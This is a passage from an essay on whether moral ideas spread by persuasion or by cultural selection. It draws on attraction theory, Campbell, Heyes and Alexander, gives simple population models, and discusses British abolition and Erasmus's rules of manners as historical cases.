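If 10% of people hold A at the start, its share rises to 36%, 52%, 61% and 67% over the next four rounds and keeps approaching 75%. If everyone holds A at the start, its share falls to 90%, 84% and 80%, also approaching 75%. At 75% the changes balance. In a town of ten thousand, 7,500 people then teach A, and a tenth of their pupils (750) end up with B. The other 2,500 people teach B, and three tenths of their pupils (also 750) end up with A. The share holding A stays at 75%, although 1,500 newcomers in every round disagree with the person who taught them.

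Every teacher has exactly one pupil, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero, and A did not reach 75% by attracting more pupils. B never dies out, because some pupils of teachers who hold A keep arriving at B. Under content bias, by contrast, the favoured idea would spread until everyone held it.

A could still be said to have an advantage in copying, since 90% of its teachers pass it on intact and only 70% of B's do. Claidière and colleagues give an example without such an advantage. Their tables contain *impacts* instead of probabilities, where an impact is the average number of new cases of one type that each existing case of another type adds in the next round. The rows don't have to add up to one, because some people have more listeners than others. To find an idea's next share, we multiply each idea's current share by its impact on that idea, add up the results, and divide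 by the total of these sums for all the ideas.

Their example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin and pronounced either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". They made up these impacts:

| Pronunciation now | Adds "dar-ta" | Adds "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation leads to five more cases of itself, so neither reproduces itself better than the other. "Dar-ta" leads to more new cases in total, counting both pronunciations (9 against 5.1). Yet if "day-ta" starts at one case in a thousand, it climbs to 86% and stays there. This is because people who hear "dar-ta" often turn it into "day-ta", which fits better with the other sounds of English, and the reverse is rare.

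Tables like these can also combine attraction with selection. Suppose that people in the town who hold B are keener to talk, so each teaches two newcomers. The second row of the first table then doubles, to 0.6 and 1.4, and A settles at 50% instead of 75%. An even split between two moral views could therefore mean that they are equally appealing, or that people tend to drift towards one while supporters of the other teach more newcomers.

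### Rebuilding an argument

Following an argument is a clear case of rebuilding, because people rarely state all their premises. Someone who hears "pigs suffer on farms, so don't buy bacon" has to work out how the first half supports the second. One listener might supply the premise that buying bacon pays for more pigs to be farmed. Another might feel that the flesh of an animal that suffered is unclean. Both stop buying bacon and say the argument convinced them, but they have accepted different arguments.

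Rebuilding can improve an argument. A listener who sees what a muddled speaker means can repair the reasoning, as the student repaired the spelling, and pass on the improved version. A good argument could therefore survive a long series of careless speakers, whereas exact copying would preserve every mistake. So when people who start with different views reason about a question and end up agreeing, the reasons may explain why they agree.

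Sperber (2014), in comments written after a workshop that Dennett had convened, counts rational thought as one psychological factor of attraction among many. If people see two tools and can tell that one works better, they will drift towards it, much as English speakers drifted towards the pronunciation "day-ta". Treating the two cases alike is convenient for building a model, but users can see why the better tool is better, while "day-ta" is just easier for English speakers to say. To know whether a moral idea spread by argument, we need to know which case it resembles, and we can't learn that from the table, which would be the same for both.

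Agreement doesn't show that people were reasoning well. Morin's *When does psychology drive culture?* (2011) discusses a game of tag in which the touch passes on an imaginary infection, which American children call "cooties". Children in Britain, Madagascar, India and Japan play similar games, which apparently arose independently. In some versions, the children decide that one or two unlucky classmates carry the infection, and shun them. The psychologist Lawrence Hirschfeld thinks the game draws on the same mental habits as racial and caste prejudice, while Jonathan Haidt connects it with moral thinking that relies on disgust. Morin calls both ideas very tentative. Whatever the explanation, children in different parts of the world have converged on the view that some classmates are untouchable, though there is no good argument for it.

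Morin conjectures that shared psychology matters most when an idea has to pass through many people, each of whom reaches only a few others. Playground games spread this way. If children belong to a playground from the age of six to twelve, about a sixth of them leave every year, and a game that has lasted sixty years has survived ten complete changes of membership. Games that weren't catchy have disappeared. Christian missionaries in the Solomon Islands, by contrast, could spread a doctrine as puzzling as the Trinity because they taught people by the hundreds and had institutions to store and repeat what they taught. If Morin is right, an intricate moral argument might last for centuries in universities, but in everyday conversation it would tend to become more intuitive, whether or not the intuitive version was sound.

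Sperber also suggests that it is in some ways easier to trust something we don't fully understand, because we can't properly evaluate it. This might help intricate arguments spread outside universities too. A listener who could find the flaw in a clear argument may assume that cleverer people have checked an obscure one.

In the example of the two views about meat, three in ten pupils of people who hold B end up with A. They may have noticed that the argument they heard was about suffering, and that it doesn't apply to an animal that lived well and died painlessly. In that case they kept the part of the view that the argument supports, and the drift towards A was a response to reasons. Or they may have wanted to go on eating meat from farms that treat animals well. To find out, we could give the teachers of B an argument that does support their conclusion, such as one about killing instead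 of suffering, and run the process again. If the rate of switching to A fell from 0.3 to 0.1, A would settle at 50%, and we could conclude that the gap in the old argument had mattered. If the rate stayed at 0.3, the pupils probably switched because they wanted to keep eating meat.

### Two schools, one process?

Acerbi and Mesoudi think much of the dispute between attraction theorists and modellers of biased copying comes from two uses of the word "attraction". In the *narrow* sense, it means that people change ideas in a consistent direction as they pass them on. This seems to Acerbi and Mesoudi to be the same as guided variation, which Boyd and Richerson modelled in 1985. In the *extended* sense, it covers any directional change, including the effects of prestige and conformity, which makes it hard to distinguish from cultural evolution as a whole.

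Claidière and colleagues intend the extended sense. In their tables, selection occurs when each idea adds almost nothing but copies of itself. If A adds 4 of its own kind, B adds 5 of its own and each adds only 0.001 of the other, B takes over almost completely, just as a fitter gene would. They conclude that selection is a special case of attraction, and that we should ask how much of the attraction in a given case is due to selection. Scott-Phillips and colleagues likewise deny that their approach just restates the older one in new terms.

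The attraction theorists are right about the mathematics. Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that a more general theory isn't automatically better. Geneticists do well with a theory that assumes accurate copying, because genes are copied accurately. Whether students of culture need the more general theory depends on how often people change what they pass on.

An earlier exchange had tried to settle this with models. Henrich and Boyd imagined some people who think the moon has wishes and intentions, some who think it is a big rock, and others with views in between, who drift towards the closer extreme. If learners are even slightly more likely to choose a teacher on the "rock" side, everyone eventually believes the moon is a rock, however strongly the other view appeals to them. Selection therefore seemed always to beat attraction. Claidière and Sperber answered in 2007 that this result depends on assuming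 that nobody drifting towards one extreme ever switches to the other, and that selection favours an extreme rather than a view in between. Without those assumptions, both selection and attraction affect the outcome, as they did in the town when the supporters of B had twice as many pupils. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this answer more convincing but doubt that models alone can decide the matter.

They knew of only one experiment that had directly compared rebuilding ideas with choosing among them. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas had people retell urban legends along a chain, and the disgusting parts survived better than the rest. In a second version, people couldn't change the stories and only chose which ones to read and pass on. Disgusting stories did better here too, and the less disgusting material had vanished by the end, whereas some of it had survived the retelling. Choosing seems to have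 had a larger effect than rebuilding on these stories, but people choosing which urban legend to repeat aren't weighing a moral argument.

Whether an idea seems copied or rebuilt also depends on how much detail we compare. Two people who tell the story of Cinderella will use different words but keep the plot, so the plot seems copied even though the sentences seem rebuilt. Similarly, if we record only that someone objects to eating meat because of suffering, her argument may seem identical to her neighbour's, even though they have filled in different premises. The essence that Dawkins thought all biologists shared was also a description that left out this kind of detail.

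Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a study by Lada Adamic and colleagues of social media messages that asked users to copy them by hand instead of pressing a button to share them. About 11% of the copies contained a change, and not all the changes were random. One message began "No one should die because they can't afford health insurance". Conservatives turned it into "no one should die because the government is involved with health care". Both versions open with a premise that hardly anyone rejects, but people used it to argue for opposite policies. Someone who counted only the opening words would wrongly conclude that a single moral idea was spreading widely.

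## Philosophical arguments over whether persuasion is selection

Theorists of cultural evolution can all include persuasion in their models, but that doesn't settle whether persuasion is a kind of selection. The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that every gain in knowledge comes from selection, which would include whatever people learn from a good argument. Heyes credits people's intelligence when they adopt an idea because they see its merits. Both descriptions may be correct, and it may matter more whether an idea's soundness affects how common it becomes.

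### Campbell's case for selection

The simplest argument that persuasion is selection starts from the claim that selection happens wherever things vary, reproduce with some resemblance and differ in how well they reproduce. The town's views about meat meet these conditions, since people hold different views, teach them to each other and find some more convincing than others. Lewens (2024) points out in *Cultural Selection* that Darwin applied the conditions to words as well as animals. The conditions leave open why people prefer one variant to another, so an argument can be one selecting force among many, alongside prestige and conformity.

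Campbell went further and believed that a process of "blind variation and selective retention" lies behind all real increases in knowledge, and behind everything else that fits its environment. The process needs a way to produce variants without foresight about which will work, a consistent way to weed out the bad ones, and a way to preserve the rest.

This seems wrong about people, who rarely try things at random. Kayak builders don't lash together random pieces of bone, wood and leaf to see what floats. Campbell replied that the knowledge that lets them skip hopeless designs came from earlier blind trial and error. He called such knowledge a *vicarious selector* because it eliminates bad options before the environment does. Pain works in the same way. A child who burns a finger learns to avoid the stove, so this avoidance doesn't have to evolve through the deaths of children who touch stoves.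 Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, explains that these selectors form a hierarchy, because knowledge that screens new trials can itself vary and undergo selection. On this view, a doctor who thinks over the argument about suffering is trying out objections in her head and discarding those that fail. When she repeats the argument to a friend, the friend's knowledge screens it again.

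The best reason to accept Campbell's view is that nobody can use knowledge they don't yet have, so a search beyond what is known must be partly blind. But Gary Cziko concedes in *Without Miracles* (1995) that the theory, put this way, may be true by definition. If every step into the unknown counts as blind, no discovery could be evidence against it. Cziko thinks the theory can also be stated in a form that evidence could refute. The attraction theorist Christophe Heintz objects that Campbell only assumed that blind variation and selective retention drive science. A listener who repairs a muddled speaker's reasoning, for instance, doesn't seem to be varying it blindly.

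Some philosophers have described science as a process of selection. Karl Popper saw it as a series of conjectures that scientists try to refute. David Hull argued in 1988 that scientists compete to get colleagues to use and credit their work. If he was right, good theories can spread even among scientists who care mostly about their reputations, because colleagues who build on a false result soon run into trouble and stop relying on its author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* notes that Hull regarded his account as only a first step. It also describes a difficulty for all such accounts. We usually expect free inquiry to converge on the truth, but biological evolution tends to produce diversity.

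Hull's mechanism would be weaker in moral debate, where someone who relies on a bad argument may never notice anything amiss.

Campbell did not think that selection guarantees truth. His last paper, *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997), was edited by Heyes, his former student, and Barbara Frankel, his widow, after he died in 1996. In it he insisted that coming through a process of selection isn't enough to justify scientific theories, since religious beliefs can come through one too. He added that much of the selection within science works against truth, especially the selection that keeps scientific communities together. A junior researcher may keep her job because she agrees with the head of her laboratory, and the head's opinions will then spread whether or not they are true. Campbell still thought that science deserved more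 trust than religion, and offered a selectionist explanation of why. So even someone who thinks all knowledge comes from selection has to distinguish selection that favours true ideas from selection that doesn't.

### Heyes's second and third ways

Heyes asks how human thought and behaviour come to fit the world. One way is through genes. The "second way" is through intelligence, when people work out new solutions, see which are better and adopt those. The "third way" would be cultural selection in the strong sense, which doesn't depend on anyone seeing why the better ideas are better. Heyes compares her question of whether genes and human design are the only ways for behaviour to become adapted with Darwin's question of whether God's design was the only way for bodies to become adapted.

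Persuasion by good reasons is an example of the second way. If a woman stops buying bacon because she realizes that her money pays for more pigs to suffer, she has worked out part of how she should live, with some help from the person who gave her the argument.

The third way needs what Heyes calls "dumb" choices, which can still involve a lot of thought. The novice who copies the boat-builder with the biggest fleet may spend weeks comparing fleets, but his choice is dumb in her sense because he relies on a rule about who knows best. "On questions about food, do what the doctor does" is a similar rule. If the doctor were an unusually good judge of moral arguments, people who followed the rule would adopt better moral views without assessing any arguments themselves. Strong selection could then spread a conclusion that the doctor had reached by reasoning.

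The third way also needs two kinds of accurate copying. *One-shot fidelity* means that the learner gets the idea right when she first acquires it. *Recurrent fidelity* means that she then keeps it unchanged until she passes it on, so that later learners can build on any improvement it contains. Heyes gives an example from her own baking. Her mother taught her that women from her side of the River Medway in Kent decorate apple pies with pastry leaves of oak, ash and elm. Heyes has made every apple pie that way, so she has never found out whether another decoration would be quicker or prettier.

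Reasoning can undermine both requirements. People often change what they have learned when they think about it, and this reduces recurrent fidelity. They may also see which of two ideas is better, and then their choice is smart. In the textbook version of content bias, learners judge how well each available variant works and copy the best. Heyes points out that this would take remarkable intelligence, and that any resulting improvement would belong to the second way. Dual-inheritance theory treats arguments mainly as a source of content bias, so its case for strong selection is weakest when people argue well.

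This is a good objection to the textbook version, but people can respond to an idea's content without seeing its merits. They might refuse bad-smelling meat out of disgust, knowing nothing about bacteria. The habit would spread because of its content and protect their health without anyone understanding why. Here content bias would help strong selection, because the threat to strong selection comes from insight, which content bias needn't involve.

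Most people who accept an argument understand only part of it. Someone may see that the conclusion about bacon follows from the premises but take a vet's word that pigs suffer. She has made a smart choice about the reasoning and a dumb one about the biology. Heyes's definition allows for this mix, since it requires only that improvement is not due *solely* to smart choices. So the part of persuasion that consists of seeing a good reason belongs under the second way, but not all persuasion does.

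### Who benefits, and do we need selection at all?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that dual-inheritance theorists offer explanations by selection in a strict sense. Heyes reports his complaint that they rarely say who or what benefits, or how, when they call one cultural trait fitter than another. Tim Lewens has similar doubts. Heyes suspects that the theorists do mean to explain by selection but haven't yet filled in the details. In the town, the spread of the belief about meat might benefit the animals, the believers' health, the believers' reputations, or nobody. We could know exactly how fast the belief spread without knowing which of these was true.

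Lewens also shows that whether persuasion counts as selection depends on the definition. The population geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman defined cultural selection by how readily people accept a trait. Jonathan Birch and Heyes define one form of it by how many learners a trait attracts to the people who have it. Lewens imagines an obvious trick for pressing several keys at once on a computer. As computers spread, everybody works out the trick alone, so acceptance rises quickly although nobody attracts any learners. If the townspeople gave up meat after thinking about it in private, their change of view would also count as selection under Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's definition but not under Birch and Heyes's.

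Richerson and Boyd sometimes use a stricter definition of selection, under which even a steady series of improvements may not count. Suppose two methods of building a kayak have equally popular teachers. Pupils remember the second method better because its steps make more sense, so it spreads. A still better method later replaces it in the same way. On this definition, the kayaks improve through content bias rather than selection, because no teacher attracts more pupils than another. Lewens concludes that cultural selection isn't necessary for cultural adaptation. He sees no need to pick one correct definition, as long as people say which one they are using.

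Darwin used selection sparingly when he explained morality. According to Lewens, he thought that natural selection had shaped people's early instincts, and that competition between tribes had widened their sympathies beyond the family. But he attributed later improvements in moral rules to language, reasoning, and experience of what makes people better off. He thought that once people felt sympathy for strangers in their own nation, only an artificial barrier stopped them from extending it to all nations. Darwin's explanation doesn't depend on whether reasoning is itself a process of selection, though Campbell could have argued that it is.

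Intelligence and selection can also help each other. Lewens notes that no inventor is clever enough to design a perfect steam engine in one go. When a fairly good design spreads, more people tinker with it, and somebody is more likely to find the next improvement. The same could happen with arguments. Suppose that each year one believer in a thousand finds and repairs a flaw in the argument against meat. With 1,000 believers in the town, we should expect one repair a year, and with 4,000, four. Each repair takes intelligence, but the argument improves faster because it has spread, and it may end up better than any one person could have made it.

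### Arguments as asymmetric weapons

Both descriptions can be true of the same event. The belief about meat may have spread because it gained more converts than its rival, and those people may have converted because they saw that the argument for it was good.

On this view, the important question is whether the belief would have spread as well if the argument for it had been bad. The less it would have spread, the more selection depends on the argument's soundness. The answer may vary with the setting, since the same argument may face close scrutiny in a seminar and hardly any at a rally.

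In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls reasoned debate an *asymmetric weapon*, one that works better for the side that is right. Violence is symmetric, because bad people can punch as hard as good people. Documentaries are symmetric too. A health agency can film a smoker who died of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whom tobacco-funded research saved from an asbestos-related cancer. If both hire good film-makers, the films may be equally convincing, and the side that is right would win only by coincidence.

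He illustrates the advantage of debate with a story about a psychiatrist whose patient believes their roles are reversed. They agree to both take a drug that cures delusions. Each expects it to cure the other, and it works on whichever one is deluded. Similarly, a vegetarian and a cattle farmer could agree to a fair debate without agreeing on who is right. If debate is asymmetric, it will tend to favour the better view, even though the two of them couldn't have said beforehand which view that was. In this respect, persuasion resembles strong selection, although someone convinced by the debate does see a reason at the end.

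Alexander sets demanding conditions for such a debate. Both people must want to take part, be willing to change their minds and stick to the subject, and there must be no audience that rewards quick put-downs. Even then he expects slow and partial results. His central argument is that logic, done properly, can prove only true things. But this holds only if the premises are true, and whether real listeners find sound arguments more convincing depends on how good they are at spotting flaws.

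Alexander later argued in *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) that debate might favour the wrong side when the easy arguments support it and the difficult ones support the truth. More debate could then move people away from the truth until they had thought long enough to reach the difficult arguments. He thinks, for example, that members of Congress and other senior US officials should earn a million dollars a year, because this would cost about two dollars a person and slightly better decisions would repay it many times over. But he expects to lose a public argument about it, because his opponents need only ask why he wants to give millionaires more money while single mothers go hungry.

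People may also have good reasons that they can't put into words. Alexander says that it is easy to get autistic patients to admit that their flapping movements do them no good. Patients who lose this argument tend to find another psychiatrist. The movements probably do help them feel better, but most of them can't explain how, so they lose the argument even though they are right.

These examples show that the asymmetry can point the wrong way, but not how often it does. They also give some reason to be careful with customs that nobody can justify. But Alexander warns against treating a custom's survival as evidence that it is ethical. He says that many cultures may have taken to eating meat because it is nourishing, and that there is no reason why the animals' suffering should have affected cultural evolution.

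### An illustration: 49 rounds

Even a small persuasive advantage for an unsound argument can matter a lot. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a sound argument for one idea convinces 30% of the people who hear it, while an unsound argument for a rival idea convinces 33%. At first only 1% of people hold the rival idea. In each round, everyone puts their current view aside and listens to randomly chosen people, one after another, until somebody convinces them.

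If *p* is the share of people who hold the rival idea, its share in the next round is

p′ = 0.33p / (0.33p + 0.30(1 − p))

This is the standard equation for selection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states as the old share multiplied by the idea's fitness and divided by the average fitness. Here an idea's fitness is the persuasiveness of the argument for it. The equation is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the share who hold the rival idea divided by the share who don't. The odds grow by a factor of 0.33/0.30, or 1.1, each round.

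The rival idea starts at 1% and reaches about 3% after 12 rounds, 9% after 24, 24% after 36 and just under 52% after 49. Those 49 rounds take about four years if people have one such exchange a month, or 49 minutes if they have one a minute.

The difference that causes this would be easy to overlook. An experimenter would need nearly 4,000 listeners per argument to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 33%.

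The speed depends on everyone starting afresh in each round. If people instead hear one person with a random view per round and keep their old view unless that person convinces them, the rival idea needs about 155 rounds to win a majority. That is nearly thirteen years at one exchange a month, or just over two and a half hours at one a minute.

A few careful listeners can reverse the result. If one in eleven of the people whom the unsound argument would have convinced spots the flaw and rejects the argument, its persuasiveness falls from 33% to 30% and it loses its advantage. If slightly more do, the unsound idea starts to lose ground. This works only if those listeners reject the sound argument less often, so distrusting all arguments equally gives the sound ones no advantage.

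### Where our standards come from

Dawkins's defence of science faced the difficulty that scientists learn their standards from one another. We also learn many of our standards for a good argument from other people, and those standards may have spread because they were catchy or because admired people held them. Heyes argues that people inherit many of their ways of thinking through culture, as well as particular thoughts. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin held that ideas of rationality are local and evolve. If so, when we say that an argument won because it was sound, we may mean only that it suited standards that had won earlier. To justify those standards, we would need other standards, which also have a history, and so on without end.

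However, a standard can be good wherever it came from. Children learn from teachers that seven times eight is 56, but they can check it by laying out seven rows of eight stones. They can check rules of inference too. Suppose a school teaches that if all As are Bs and all Cs are Bs, then all Cs are As. A pupil might notice that, since all dogs and all cats are mammals, this rule implies that all cats are dogs. She would have good reason to reject the rule, even if everyone she admired believed it. We can therefore ask whether a standard, like an argument, would have spread as well if it had led people from true premises to false conclusions.

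The objection also undermines itself if someone takes it too far. Alexander makes a similar point about writers who cite studies to show that facts don't persuade people, since they evidently expect the studies to persuade their readers. Anyone who argues that no reason is really good, because we inherited our standards, is offering that inheritance as a good reason. This shows that nobody can consistently argue for complete scepticism, but it doesn't prove that our standards are correct. Campbell accepted a similar limit in the case of science. He thought selection could explain how science came to describe nature successfully, but only if we first assume that science sometimes does.

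Moral premises are harder to check than multiplication, but some of them may owe less to other people's opinions than the objection suggests. Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget*, distinguishes learning *from* others, which transfers something they know or believe, from learning *about* them. A child who sees her father recoil from a plate of horse meat may learn from him that eating horses is wrong, although he gives no reason and may not have meant to teach her anything. A child who pushes a friend and sees him cry learns something about the friend, namely that pushing hurts him, without anyone passing on a moral view. Heyes says she does not yet know how much of morality people inherit culturally.

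Even if children learn for themselves that pushing hurts and that pigs can suffer, they still have to decide how much this matters. The premise that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a slight benefit compares the suffering with the benefit, and observation can't show whether that comparison is right. A vegetarian and a cattle farmer may disagree about how much a pig's suffering should count, and both may have learned their answers from their parents. The worry about inherited standards is much harder to answer in such a case.

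## Historical cases: abolition, manners and the causes of moral change

In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) points out that for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the Atlantic slave trade at all saw it as an unalterable part of the world. In 1787 a small group in London founded a committee to abolish it. In 1792 alone, Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, with about 390,000 signatures. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the British Empire.

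The campaigners for abolition published a great deal, so we know what they argued. If good reasons have ever changed how people in a country view a moral question, abolition is one of the most likely cases.

### What the campaigners argued

Many of the abolitionists' arguments appealed to consistency. The potter Josiah Wedgwood made a medallion showing an African man in chains, with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" The implied argument was that anyone who would have been outraged by the kidnapping and sale of an English child had to find a relevant difference between that and the enslavement of Africans, or change their mind about the slave trade.

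The campaigners also gave people facts. A famous print of the slave ship *Brookes* showed how tightly captains packed people below deck. William Fox calculated in a 1791 pamphlet that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving up sugar for 21 months. His figure is open to dispute, but he saw that his argument needed a premise connecting sugar buyers with the plantation, much as the argument about meat needed one about buying bacon.

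These were good arguments by standards both sides could apply. The conclusions followed, the main factual premises were true, and most readers already accepted the moral premise for people like themselves. So persuasion is a plausible explanation. But Wedgwood's medallion was also pretty, and fashionable women wore it in bracelets and hairpins, some probably because their friends did. We know much more about what the campaigners wrote than about why 390,000 people signed.

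The case of John Newton, who captained slave ships as a young man, shows how hard it is to tell whether argument or social pressure changed someone's mind. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens with his story. Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade until later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. By then he had known for decades what their pamphlets described, because he had seen it himself, and he must have known the Golden Rule for at least as long. Perhaps the campaign made him apply the rule to the slave trade for the first time, or perhaps he came to feel ashamed once people he respected condemned what he had done.

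### Interests, honour, churches and revolts

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when its economic value declined. If so, the moral arguments mostly served to justify a decision that people made for other reasons. But according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, New World slavery was very profitable, and the historian Seymour Drescher has described Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade as "econocide".

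This is strong evidence against the simplest economic explanation. It doesn't show that the arguments overcame people's self-interest, because most of the people who signed petitions weren't the ones who bore the losses. A Manchester weaver, for example, owned no plantation and lost little when the trade ended. Most of the planters, who had a lot to lose, remained unconvinced. In the northern United States, self-interest sometimes favoured abolition. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites many Northerners' fear that rich slave owners would buy up the best land and leave none for free white farmers.

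National pride may explain more of the timing. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown attributes the campaign's start in the late 1780s to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. The two sides in that war had accused each other of hypocrisy. Samuel Johnson asked in 1775 why the loudest "yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers. This was a sound point about consistency, but he made it to embarrass the Americans. After Britain lost, it could claim the moral high ground by supporting abolition. People could have supported abolition for the sake of Britain's reputation without caring much about the argument.

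American colonists also had mixed motives. Before the Revolution, leading settlers from Massachusetts to Virginia tried to restrict the import of slaves, largely because they wanted to decide for themselves who came to their colonies. The enslaved population was already growing without imports, so the settlers gave up little. The moral case would probably have mattered much less if they had needed the trade.

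Religious networks spread the arguments around the country. The historian Orville Vernon Burton notes that Quakers set up the first British abolitionist organisation in 1783, and that nine of the twelve founders of the London committee were Quakers. In Parliament, the evangelical William Wilberforce kept campaigning for abolition through the 1790s. According to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, he wrote in the year of the ban on the slave trade that slavery itself should continue for a while, because the slaves were not yet capable of freedom. Someone moved only by consistency would have found it hard to oppose the trade and still accept slavery. The networks explain how the arguments reached people, but they could have spread bad arguments just as far.

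Enslaved people did a great deal to end slavery themselves. James Somerset escaped from his owner in London, was caught and faced shipment to Jamaica. His godparents went to court, and in 1772 Lord Mansfield ordered his release. Burton adds that much of the public wrongly concluded that slavery was now illegal in Britain, and this mistake may have helped make it seem un-British. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and eventually founded Haiti. A large revolt in Jamaica began at Christmas 1831, less than two years before the act that ended slavery there.

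Revolts made slavery more expensive to defend, which could move a government that cared nothing for the slaves. Revolts by tens of thousands of slaves were also evidence against the planters' claim that their slaves were content. A reader who changed her mind after reading the news from Jamaica may have been responding to a good reason, though nobody had put it to her as an argument.

Anderson gives this kind of action a central role. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she studies the American movement and concludes that arguments such as the Golden Rule were largely ineffective, because power and hierarchy bias moral beliefs. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she proposes that people improve their principles by testing them in "experiments in living", and that they correct their biases better when everyone affected takes part. Her examples include Haiti, Jamaica and the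 United States, which all had to work out what free labour would mean after slavery.

This would make experience a source of good reasons. But most of these experiments came too late to influence the petitioners of 1792, though they could have influenced Brazil, which abolished slavery in 1888. The Golden Rule may have failed in America because so many people there had money in slavery, and it may have worked better on Manchester weavers.

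Another possibility is that people always knew slavery was wrong but could not imagine managing without it. If so, pointing out the wrong would achieve little until people could see a practical alternative. The town's meat-eaters might be in the same position until they can buy a decent vegetarian substitute.

### Old arguments and new audiences

Many of the arguments against slavery were old, so their content can't by itself explain why opinion moved when it did. Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery unjust because it rests on force. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, cited the Golden Rule against slavery in 1688, 99 years before the London committee was formed. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, a study for the Sentience Institute, quote the historian Robert Fogel's remark that slavery "stood above criticism for 3,000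 years". Fogel exaggerates, but the early critics did fail to start a mass movement.

This timing test can mislead, because ideas may spread slowly at first. Suppose one person in our town of ten thousand thinks it is wrong to eat meat, and the belief spreads through yearly conversations at the same rate as before. After 25 years there are about 95 believers, whom a historian could easily miss. Believers make up 13% of the town after 40 years and a majority after 50. The belief seems to become popular suddenly, although the argument was equally convincing all along and nothing else changed.

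Steady growth in the number of people who accept an argument can explain a delay of decades, but not one of two thousand years. Even at 1% a year, the number would increase more than 400 million-fold in that time. Something must have kept the ancient arguments from spreading, or people must have forgotten them.

In *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, the economist Robin Hanson contrasts moral change in general with technical progress. When researchers invent a new statistical test, we can follow it from the inventors to the teachers and then to the users, and the details of the test affect the results. Morality seems to him more like deciding what to keep in which drawer at home. People can usually give a reason for their choice, but the stock of reasons hardly improves from one generation to the next. He finds that the moral arguments people cite resemble long-known ones. He suspects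 that they often justify behaviour that would have happened anyway, because people were becoming richer and safer or because standards were drifting.

Many arguments have failed to change behaviour for long. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* mentions the Indian emperor Ashoka, who forbade the slaughter of animals in the third century BCE, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote essays against the criminalisation of sodomy but didn't publish them in his lifetime because he expected ridicule. We can learn little from Bentham's case about how persuasive his arguments were, since hardly anyone could read them, but it does suggest that the audience matters.

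A commenter on the post replies that thinkers may influence the course of history at the right moment. Economic conditions could limit which moral views people are able to act on, while arguments influence which of those views they choose. Another essay in The New York Review of Books, on the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's account of honour, describes a similar pattern in the case of duelling. Traditional arguments against it gained new force when social classes and public opinion changed.

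New facts can also revive an old argument. The Golden Rule was already ancient in 1788, but few Britons had seen a plan of a slave ship. Defenders of the trade claimed that it trained sailors for the navy, but Thomas Clarkson, a founder of the London committee, went through ships' records and found that it killed sailors in large numbers. An argument becomes stronger in practice when one of its premises is newly established, even if the principle behind it hasn't changed.

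The timing test can show that something besides the content of an argument was needed, but not that the content was unimportant. To find out whether the quality of the arguments mattered, we would need to compare them with bad arguments made to the same audience at the same time. The defenders of the slave trade also had pamphlets, newspapers and allies in Parliament, but they gathered far fewer signatures. This is some evidence that the better case had an advantage with the public, though the abolitionists were also better organised.

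### Erasmus's rules for boys

Some norms seem to have lasted with little help from argument. In 1530 the scholar Erasmus published *On Good Manners for Boys*, which went through 130 editions. In *On the Genealogy of Norms*, Nichols (2002) used it to test whether emotion affects which norms survive. He predicted that rules against disgusting acts would be more likely to survive than other rules, because people remember things that arouse strong emotions and are more likely to enforce and pass on a rule they remember.

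According to Morin, Nichols tested this by giving the rules from several representative sections of the book to two independent groups of coders. One group used a checklist to decide whether each forbidden act would provoke "core disgust", the kind of disgust that psychologists think is much the same in all cultures. The other group decided whether each rule was still part of the manners they knew. Most of the rules against disgusting acts had survived, and most of the others had not.

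The sociologist Norbert Elias, whose work inspired the study, thought manners became cleaner because Europeans gradually came to find more things repugnant. Nichols thinks instead that their sense of disgust stayed the same while the rules that didn't appeal to it died out. This would be selection by content, without anyone having to weigh reasons for or against a rule.

Using separate groups of coders is a good precaution, because nobody who judged whether an act was disgusting also judged whether the rule against it had survived. But the modern coders had all grown up with the surviving rules. If we find it disgusting to wipe one's nose on one's sleeve partly because our parents forbade it, the rule's survival has caused some of the disgust. That would fit Elias's explanation better. A checklist of core disgust reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

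Disgusting acts also tend to spread disease. *Disgust as an adaptive system for disease avoidance behaviour* cites Nichols's study and explains that many manners keep people away from one another's infectious material. The rules may therefore have survived partly because they were useful. This would be a case of strong selection if nobody understood why they worked, but partly a case of good reasoning if parents noticed that dirty children fell ill.

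Morin points out that the effect would have been hard to detect a few years after the book appeared, when Erasmus's fame would have helped all his rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of the rules against disgusting acts survive each decade, compared with 96% of the others. The difference is only three percentage points after ten years, but after 470 years 62% of the first group survive and 15% of the second. Emotion could therefore have little influence in any one decade and still largely determine the outcome over centuries. A bias this weak would not explain why the British public turned against the slave trade within a few years. The print of the *Brookes* aroused much stronger feelings, but horror at it was also a response to a relevant fact.

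### Does reasoning cause moral progress?

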